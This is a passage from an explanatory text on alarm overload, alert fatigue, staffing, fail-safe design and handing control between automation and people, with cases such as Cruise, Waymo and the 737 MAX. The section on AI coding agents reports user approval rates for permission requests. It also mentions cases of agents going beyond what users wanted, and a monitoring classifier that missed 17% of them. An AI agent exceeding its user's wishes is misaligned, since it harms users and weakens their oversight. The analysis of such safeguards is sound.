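Other experiments suggest that people can handle alarms at a faster rate. Chemical Processing describes two studies that the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned from Louisiana State University. In the first, students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator. They responded equally quickly at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. In the second, professional refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue.

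The professionals were no faster than the students at 10 alarms per 10 minutes, but about twice as fast at 20. A company that tests its staff only at low alarm rates could wrongly conclude that experience makes no difference.

The article calls the published limits conservative, but the participants in these experiments had no other tasks. A real operator also adjusts the process, talks to colleagues in the field and writes things down. The 19 to 26 seconds are therefore close to the best people can do, and the 49 seconds may be nearer to what they manage in practice. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. The magazine also says the published targets need more research to validate them.

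Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North America, and none stayed within the alarm limit for upsets. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may have had no serious upset during the study. At 24 of the 37, at least one ten-minute period had more than 100 alarms. The participating companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented. Reising worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems, so the paper's recommendation of more advanced alarm technology deserves some caution, though the counts themselves are straightforward.

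The share of alarms that deserve a response matters as well as the rate, and operators may ignore alarms even when the rate is low. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day. This is about two to three every ten minutes, just above the band that EEMUA called manageable. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms.

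### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because the thing it looks for is rare. Three numbers determine the share of alerts that are true:

- **Sensitivity (s):** the share of real problems that set off an alert.
- **False-alarm rate (f):** the share of problem-free cases that set off an alert anyway.
- **Base rate (p):** the share of all cases that have the problem.

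Out of all cases, a share s × p are real problems that cause an alert, and a share f × (1 − p) are false alarms. The share of alerts that are true is therefore:

s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose the delivery company installs a detector for brake faults, which occur on one trip in 1,000. The detector catches 90% of the faults and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other trips. Over 10,000 trips, it catches nine of the ten faults and gives about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts are true.

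Even if the sensor caught every fault, only ten of 210 alerts would be true, which is less than 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of true alerts to 31%. For rare problems, the false-alarm rate usually matters most. The easiest way to reduce it is to raise the threshold for an alert, but that makes the detector miss more real faults.

An operator who dismisses every brake alert without looking will be right 96% of the time, so her experience rewards the habit.

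### Alert fatigue in hospitals

People respond less to alerts after receiving too many that don't matter, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

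Doctors who prescribe drugs by computer face a similar problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since an alert about a drug interaction may be correct yet useless to a doctor who has already planned to monitor the patient for it. A high override rate could mean careless doctors or bad alerts, so it is harder to judge an alert system by that rate.

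*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same consultation. Acceptance also fell with repeated reminders for the same patient. The study was observational, and consultations with many reminders probably involve sicker patients, so some of the fall may have other causes. Designers still have a reason to count the total number of alerts each person receives, since each alert that one team adds may make all the others less effective.

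### Approving an AI agent's actions

Permission requests from AI agents create the same problem. Many coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, ask for approval before they change a file or run a command. This makes the user an operator whose job is to catch harmful actions.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Careful reviewers would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who refuses 7% turns down 70 of those 1,000, and at most one of the 70 is harmful. She therefore gets almost no practice at recognising harmful requests.

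Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users fully automated approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Experienced users may have moved their attention from routine approvals to the moments when the agent goes wrong, which would be sensible. A more worrying possibility is that they might now be watching automation and hoping to notice its errors, which Bainbridge considered people bad at. Usage logs can't show which is true, because they record clicks and interruptions but not the harmful actions that nobody noticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. In a controlled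 test, researchers would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them.

Developers can also make many permission requests unnecessary. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Anthropic's use of a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files an agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. The agent works inside those limits without asking. Anthropic says this reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The company is reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't measure accidents, but the method is sound in principle because nobody needs to approve an action that the sandbox makes harmless.

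### Reducing the load step by step

The designer starts by counting everything that demands the operator's attention in each period of about ten minutes. Daily averages are misleading, because 144 alarms a day could arrive one every ten minutes or all within a quarter of an hour. The count should include phone calls, paperwork and the effort of managing the automation itself, such as changing its settings or searching through its screens. O'Hara and colleagues advise designers to minimize this secondary work. Questionnaires in which operators rate their own workload can reveal demands that logs don't record.

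Next, the designer removes every alert that needs no action. IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that requires no action belongs in a log or on a status display. Stanton and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of alarms led to any action. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the operator must have time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. If nobody can write down what the operator should do when an alert appears, or if the operator could never do it in time, the designer should remove the alert.

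Engineers can remove many of the remaining false alerts with simple rules. One rule might hold back a low-pressure alarm until a pump has been running for ten seconds, since the pressure is always low when a pump starts. Another might set a gap, called hysteresis, between the reading that triggers an alarm and the reading that clears it. If a temperature alarm sounds at 90 degrees and clears only below 88, small fluctuations around 90 no longer set it off repeatedly.

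The designer then ranks the remaining alarms by priority. In the Louisiana experiment with professionals, 5% of alarms had high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, in line with the EEMUA and ISA advice. The operators took about as long over high-priority alarms as over medium ones, and kept time for both by spending less on low-priority ones. Operators at Milford Haven could not have done this. HSE found that 87% of the refinery's 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many of them only gave information, so the ranking could not help operators decide what to do first.

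The system should group alerts that have the same cause. When a turbine shuts down, dozens of pressures and flows drop as a result, and the operator already knows why. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes software that temporarily hides the alarms expected after a shutdown and leaves the most relevant ones on the screen. In the delivery centre, a mobile network failure could stop all 40 vehicles at once. Forty separate requests at three minutes each would keep two operators busy for an hour. A single alert for the network failure, listing the affected vehicles, would let them make one decision for the whole fleet.

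The remaining information should appear where the operator acts on it, and it should describe the actual state of the equipment. At Three Mile Island, some key indicators were out of the operators' sight, and the valve light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. In the delivery centre, the request, the camera views and the possible answers should be on the same screen. When the operator tells a vehicle to stop, the screen should confirm that it has stopped only after its wheel sensors measure zero speed. Until then, the screen should show that the vehicle has received the command but is still moving.

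### Does filtering hide the alert that matters?

Any of these reductions could remove something the operator needs. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* acknowledges that companies struggle to keep operators aware of what is happening while cutting alarms, sometimes by a factor of ten.

Stanton and colleagues argue that reducing alarms has often failed to help. They describe Sanquist and Fujita's study of an advanced alarm system that used logic to remove 80% of alarms and colour to classify the rest. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than operators with a conventional display. Another study of logical alarm reduction found no improvement in performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest that apparently redundant alarms help operators follow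 how a disturbance develops, and that without them operators have to search for the same information elsewhere.

They also ran an experiment to separate two effects of filtering, which makes alarms less frequent and also raises the proportion that matter. Forty-five people sorted messages into target alarms and others while doing a second task. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. People detected targets less well when messages came every second than at the slower rates. Neither the proportion of targets nor slowing the messages from every four seconds to every eight made a significant difference.

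This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. Each combination of speed and proportion had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had to classify every message. In a hospital or a control room, people can ignore alarms, and they may learn over months that ignoring them usually does no harm. A short laboratory task can't reproduce this. The finding about speed does support slowing down a flood of messages.

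The case for filtering rests on a comparison of two losses. Suppose that an operator deals properly with a share a of the true alerts when she receives all of them. A filter lets through a share k of the true alerts, and she deals properly with a share b of those. The filter helps if:

k × b > a

In the brake example, the detector catches nine faults but mixes them with 200 false alarms. If the operator properly checks only half of the alerts, she finds four or five faults. A filter might remove 180 of the false alarms and, by mistake, one true alert. If she then properly checks all the remaining alerts, she finds eight faults. If she still checks only half, she finds about four, slightly fewer than without the filter. Sanquist and Fujita's result suggests that the share she checks properly (b) may not rise as much as the designer hopes, so the company has to measure it.

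Anthropic has published figures on k for one such filter, the "auto mode" in its 2026 report, which replaces most permission requests with a second AI model that blocks dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be quite different. The filter is a clear improvement for someone who had switched off permission requests altogether, but a careful reviewer might do better.

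A designer can limit the damage from a bad filter by letting the operator list every hidden alert on request, so that the filter changes what interrupts her without destroying information. Alerts for the worst hazards should bypass the filter. Engineers can also run it on recordings of past incidents to check whether it would have hidden the alert that mattered. Stanton and colleagues recommend defining alarms better from the start and presenting them better, rather than blocking alarms that have already gone off. Grouping alarms by priority, for example, removes nothing, and it shortened the students' response times at the highest alarm rate in the Louisiana study. The professionals gained less from it, though 80% of them preferred it.

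Showing operators all the information doesn't solve the problem either. The operators at Three Mile Island had an unfiltered panel and did not discover the open valve from it.

### Staffing for peaks

Even well-designed alerts require enough people to answer them. HSE noticed that chemical companies were reducing their operating teams and commissioned a method for judging whether a team is large enough. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out the method. A company that plans its staffing around average demand will have too few people at busy times, and the shortage grows much faster than the demand.

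The 40 delivery vehicles, for example, send 20 requests an hour. At an average of three minutes each, these would fill one operator's entire hour, so delays would build up and she could not reliably catch up. The company therefore employs two operators, and either can answer the next request.

A standard queue model can estimate how long a vehicle waits. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few take much longer than the average. For two operators, the mean wait before somebody answers is:

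mean wait = h × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here h is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time that the operators are busy. At 20 requests an hour, the operators have 60 minutes of work and 120 minutes between them to do it, so ρ is 0.5. The mean wait is 3 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 1 minute.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 75% | 4 minutes |
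| 32 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes |

On a snowy afternoon, the vehicles might send 36 requests an hour. That is less than twice the usual number, but the mean wait is about 13 times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and the operators need free time to clear each cluster before the next one. At 90% workload, each of the two operators has only six free minutes an hour, and nearly eight vehicles are waiting on average. A manager who looks only at the workload would see that the operators still have some free time, but would miss the queue.

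The 80% limit from the alarm research doesn't prevent long waits either. It limits how hard a person works, and even with it a vehicle would wait five minutes on average. The company has to decide separately how long a vehicle can safely wait.

At 36 requests an hour, a third operator would reduce the mean wait from 13 minutes to less than one. Removing a quarter of the requests would reduce it to about two and a half minutes with no new hires, so the company should remove unnecessary requests before it decides how many operators it needs.

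The model can overestimate or underestimate the queue. Vehicles that are already waiting don't send new requests, so with only 40 vehicles the real queue would be somewhat shorter. But snow, roadworks and network failures affect many vehicles at once, which makes real requests cluster more than random ones. Tired operators may also take longer than three minutes. The company can use the model for a first estimate and then replay its busiest recorded hours to see what would have happened.

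Staffing for the peak leaves people idle the rest of the time. With five vehicles on the road at night, two operators would be busy for about 6% of their time. One operator could answer the two or three requests an hour with a mean wait of under half a minute. The second could check the day's recordings for mistakes, as long as she can stop immediately when the first needs help.

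## Designing how the system fails

Even with a second operator on duty, a vehicle will sometimes get into trouble when nobody can respond in time. The designer has to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do when a part breaks, the radio link drops or the software misjudges what is on the road.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and gradual degradation

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a safe state, one in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. In most lifts, an electric current holds the brakes open, and springs close them when the current stops. A power cut therefore stops the lift even if nobody notices the failure.

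A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, which is necessary where stopping would itself be dangerous. An airliner cannot safely shut down in flight, so its controls have to keep working if a computer or hydraulic pump fails, until the crew can land. Often the system only has to keep working briefly. If an automated car's main brakes fail, it needs a second set for the few seconds it takes to stop.

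Under gradual degradation, the system gives up some functions or performance and keeps the rest. A delivery vehicle with a dirty camera might slow from 50 to 20 km/h, then end its trip early if the view gets worse. However, the operator has to recognise each reduced mode, so every added mode creates another opportunity for mode confusion.

A single system can use all of these for different faults. Draft UN text on automated driving lists fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions among the possible responses to failure, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

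In automated driving, the usual safe state is the minimal risk condition, a stable stop that the vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. The name is misleading, because the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the industry standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the standard excludes safety from its scope. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed amendment to the UN rules in May 2026 replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with the clumsier but more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

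### From a list of faults to a response

The designer begins by listing what can go wrong, often using failure modes and effects analysis, which Harrington (2025) describes step by step in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*. For each component, the analyst asks how it could fail, how that would affect the whole system, which barriers already exist, and how likely and how severe the failure would be. The method is very good at finding single points of failure, where one broken part brings down the whole system.

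Listing the ways each component can fail is much weaker as a safety analysis when no part breaks. Harrington prefers to start from the commands in a system and ask when giving or omitting each one would be dangerous. For a delivery vehicle, a list of component failures would include "the camera fails" and "the brakes leak", while a list of dangerous commands would also include "the vehicle pulls over while something is caught underneath it".

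The designer then asks whether a safe state exists in each situation, because the same fault can need different responses in different places. A stopped vehicle does little harm on a quiet street but may cause a disaster on a level crossing. Similarly, if a coding agent halts halfway through moving a database, both the old and new copies may be unusable, so engineers try to make each step reversible. Where no safe state is available, the system has to keep working until it reaches one, or avoid the situation altogether. For example, a vehicle can wait until there is room on the far side before entering a level crossing.

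Detection comes next. A broken part may fall silent, report a physically impossible value, or disagree with another part that measures the same thing. The designer has to make sure that:

detection time + response time < time until harm

Suppose an operator is driving a vehicle remotely at 50 km/h, and her controls send it a message ten times a second. If the vehicle treats the link as lost after half a second without a message, it travels 7 metres before it reacts. Moderate braking, at 4 metres per second squared, takes another 24 metres. The vehicle needs 31 metres of clear road to stop, so the company shouldn't allow remote driving at this speed where the sensors can't detect obstacles that far ahead. A shorter wait would reduce the stopping distance by a few metres, but the vehicle would brake at every brief gap in the signal.

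The designer also decides whether the operator or the machine triggers the response. If the link is lost, the operator can't trigger it because her commands no longer arrive. Other faults leave time to hand control to a person. Finally, the designer looks for hazards that the response itself creates.

| Fault | How the vehicle detects it | Response | New hazard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link lost during remote driving | No message for half a second | Brakes to a stop | It may stop on a crossing or in front of an ambulance |
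| Camera blocked by dirt | The image stays blurred while the view from other cameras changes | Slows to 20 km/h | Impatient drivers may overtake where they shouldn't |
| Main brakes losing pressure | Pressure sensor | Stops with the backup brakes | A vehicle behind may hit it |
| Possible collision | Impact sensor | Stays still and calls the operator | It may block the road, or stand somewhere that is on fire |

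### Errors that look like normal output

A dead camera sends no picture, and a temperature sensor that reports 900 degrees in a refrigerated van has clearly failed. Errors in learned models are harder to detect because a wrong answer has the same form as a right one. If the software labels a person as a road sign, the label still arrives on time and in the correct format.

The model's stated confidence doesn't reliably expose the error. Many classifiers give each possible answer a score and convert the scores to percentages with a formula called softmax. The confidence in answer i, with score zᵢ, is:

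e^zᵢ ÷ (the sum of e^z over all possible answers)

Suppose a model can classify objects only as vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists, and its scores for some object are 6, 2 and 1. Its confidence that the object is a vehicle is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or about 98%. The formula only compares these three classes with one another, and the percentages always add up to 100. A sofa in the road might produce the same scores, and the model would then classify it as a vehicle with 98% confidence.

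Developers can adjust a model so that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But they can check this only on the data they have, and it may not hold in conditions the data didn't cover. The guarantee behind conformal prediction, in which a model proposes a set of answers, has the same limit. Confidence scores are therefore least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, when the operator most needs a warning.

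A model can also miss something entirely, in which case the system detects no fault and doesn't make a safe stop. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Its stated reasons included an incident in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, though nobody was hurt. The software's confidence levels aren't public, but the cars evidently didn't treat the closure as a reason to stop.

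Since the model can't be relied on to flag its own errors, designers look for other signs of them. They can check whether the vehicle is still in the conditions it was built for, such as dry weather or roads on its map. They can also compare sensors that work on different principles, or apply simple physical rules, for example that a person who was two metres away a second ago can't have vanished. These checks are crude and will sometimes stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

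### Cruise: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped.

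Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favorably as possible. The reports still show how the car's safety response went wrong.

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. A cruder check detected something in the road ahead and triggered the emergency braking.

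The car came to rest 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its collision-detection system had wrongly registered a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the manoeuvre was already under way. The car stopped only because its software detected a slipping wheel and switched to a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

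Exponent found no failed hardware or software. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent blamed for the car continuing to move after the collision. The car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was. An analyst checking components one at a time could easily miss this combination. The two checks that helped, one for an occupied road and one for a slipping wheel, worked without identifying a person.

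Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The company said the car would have remained stationary with the update, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation. Koopman goes further, arguing that before any movement after a collision, the vehicle should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests the designers might have chosen otherwise because people had fiercely criticised earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic.

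### Waymo: safe stops that blocked a city

Two years later, Waymo's cars in San Francisco did wait for remote staff, and this caused a different problem. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

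Stopping to request help is sensible when one car meets a broken traffic light, but the power cut left hundreds of cars facing broken lights. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed at around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

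The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. By that definition, Waymo logged 1,593 stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that many stops may have had other causes, such as congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It hasn't published how many of those crossings needed a person's confirmation, so we can't tell from the 7,000 figure how well the cars would have managed alone.

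The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It says that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The agency also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders. Company representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles each remote operator covers.

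Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman's view that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports him. The lights had been failing for five hours before the requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. A company can set a limit in advance, such as accepting no new trips once answers take longer than a minute. But the cars' software also contributed by sending so many questions with the same answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars in a marked area no longer need to ask about dark lights.

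This removes the queue by removing the human check, so the company relies on the cars' own decisions when traffic is most disorderly. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but only tests can show whether it is. Removing the check also doesn't solve every problem of a stranded fleet. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Remote help that treats each car separately can't easily work out which cars to free first.

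A larger emergency could cut the cars off from remote staff altogether, for instance if an earthquake brought down the mobile network. The Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, has called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove that their cars can handle an earthquake. The regulator has since asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion in August. That decision concerned the passenger safety plan, and the Commission left the question of whether the cars can operate safely on public roads to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

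After the Cruise collision, Koopman advised waiting for remote staff, while Waymo responded to the power cut by letting its cars proceed without them. Both can be right, because moving after a collision may injure someone the sensors can't see, while a car at an unlit traffic light has a traffic rule to follow and causes more trouble the longer it waits. A designer who writes a single rule for "uncertain" situations will get one of these cases wrong.

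### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers make a system fail-operational mainly through redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do the same job. Each way is called a channel. Suppose that a braking channel fails once in 1,000 trips, and a vehicle has two. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip with a probability of:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But some causes disable both channels at once. They may share a power supply, a software error or a careless mechanic. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to estimate it is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

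βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 10%, the first term, which covers shared causes, is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The second, which covers separate failures that coincide, is negligible at less than one in a million. Both channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 trips, a hundred times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
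|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 trips |
| 1% | 91,000 trips |
| 5% | 20,000 trips |
| 10% | 10,000 trips |

A third channel would barely help if the shared causes disabled it too. The company would do better to find and remove those causes, for example by giving each channel its own power supply or by using different kinds of equipment. But nobody knows β precisely for a new design, and a small error in it changes the result a great deal.

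Air France Flight 447 is a fatal example. Over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's three airspeed probes together, and their readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a degraded mode without the usual protection against stalling. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Learned models are especially prone to shared failures. Two copies of the same model will make the same mistake on the same image, and two models trained on the same data may often do so. A human backup can also fail from the same cause as the machine. In San Francisco, the power cut disrupted traffic and overloaded the people who were supposed to help.

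Designers also have to decide what happens when channels disagree. With two channels, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which channel has it, so the system usually switches the function off, which is enough for a fail-safe design. To keep working, the system needs a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or some other evidence of which is wrong. If either of two channels can stop the vehicle, fewer dangers go unnoticed than with one channel, but there are nearly twice as many unnecessary stops.

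### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of them on each flight. Boeing had added this automatic function because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. When that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

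In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could counter this with an electric switch on the control column, but MCAS started again about five seconds after they released it. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

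Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots as the backup. In its September 2019 safety recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board said Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of these mattered while the nose kept dropping. A US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumed four.

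Pilots could sometimes manage the fault, but not reliably enough to be a good defence against a single faulty sensor. A day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew on the same aircraft met the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and landed safely with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the electric trim, but they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying, and MCAS activated again after the power came back on.

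Regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed several steps of the sequence. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The comparison deals with the original fault, and the other changes limit the damage if it fails.

Harrington adds a management cause, which would not appear in a list of components. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and its managers had chosen to correct a design flaw with automatic control instead of changing the aircraft.

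### When the machine should act without waiting

MCAS acted without waiting for the pilots, which isn't bad design in itself. Flight-envelope protection does the same on many modern airliners. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely, and the computers block commands that would take it outside that range. If a pilot on an Airbus with this protection pulls the stick fully back to avoid a mountain, the aircraft climbs as steeply as the protection allows without stalling. The pilot doesn't have to judge the limit, which few people could do in a second or two.

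The designer can compare acting at once with waiting for a person. Acting at once causes less expected harm if:

q × (1 − h) × L > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that the danger is real when the machine detects one, and h is the chance that a person would deal with it in time. L is the harm if nobody deals with it in time, and C is the harm the machine's response causes in a false alarm. The comparison assumes that the machine's response works when the danger is real and that the person would ignore a false alarm.

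Suppose a delivery vehicle detects a pedestrian two seconds ahead. Half of such detections are false, and an operator would react in time in only 5% of cases. If a collision counts as 100 units of harm and needless braking as 2, the expected harm is 47.5 units from waiting for the operator (0.5 × 0.95 × 100) and 1 unit from braking immediately (0.5 × 2), so the vehicle should brake. Now suppose it detects a slow tyre leak, again with half the alarms false. The operator would deal with 90% of real leaks in time, an ignored leak counts as 20 units of harm, and an abrupt stop on a fast road counts as 5. The expected harm is 1 unit from waiting (0.5 × 0.1 × 20) and 2.5 units from stopping (0.5 × 5), so the vehicle should ask the operator first.

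When a false alarm can do as much harm as the danger itself, L and C are equal. The machine should then act only if its alarms are more often true than false, even if no person could help. In the two MAX accidents, the response to a false alarm destroyed the aircraft. Boeing needed either much better evidence that the angle was too steep or a much weaker response, and the redesign provides some of both.

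The main argument against letting the machine act is that its evidence can be wrong in ways nobody tested. In October 2008, one of three units that supplied flight data to an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, began to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers had a filter for bad data, but it couldn't handle this pattern of spikes, and the computers pitched the nose down twice. At least 119 people were injured, many of them thrown against the cabin ceiling. The aircraft had both redundancy and envelope protection, but it still manoeuvred to avoid a danger that didn't exist.

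The other objection is that hard limits take authority away from the pilot. A hard limit suits the emergencies its designers imagined, but a pilot may one day have a good reason to exceed it. A hard limit also changes who can fairly be held responsible, since an operator who can't override the machine has no control over what it does. The Boeing 777 uses soft limits as a compromise. Its controls resist a pilot who approaches a limit but yield to enough force. This guards against clumsy commands and leaves the decision with the pilot, though it offers less protection from a pilot who is determined and mistaken.

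The delivery company could use both kinds of limit. While an operator drives a vehicle remotely, the vehicle would still brake for obstacles its sensors detect, because she sees the road with a delay. If a plastic sheet blocks the way, she could override the braking, but only at 5 km/h. At that speed the vehicle moves 1.4 metres a second, so she has time to stop if the sheet turns out to cover something solid. After a possible collision, she could not override the braking until someone at the scene had looked under the vehicle.

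## Transferring control between machine and person

An operator who steers a delivery vehicle around a plastic sheet has to take control from the software first and return it afterwards. These transfers can go wrong even if she and the software both drive well, because for a few seconds it may be unclear which of them is driving.

### The steps of a transfer

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h towards roadworks that its software can't handle. A complete transfer to the operator has seven steps:

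1. **Detect the limit early.** The vehicle learns of the roadworks from a live map or sees them with its sensors. All the later steps have to fit into the time that remains.
2. **Warn the operator.** The vehicle sends a takeover request, a signal that she must assume control (driving rules call it a transition demand). The time between the request and the moment at which control is needed is the time budget.
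3. **Convey the situation.** Her screen shows why the vehicle needs her, what it is doing now and what is around it, such as a cyclist close behind.
4. **Confirm that she is ready.** She accepts the request, and a camera checks that she is looking at the right screen. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence, because she could put it there without looking up.
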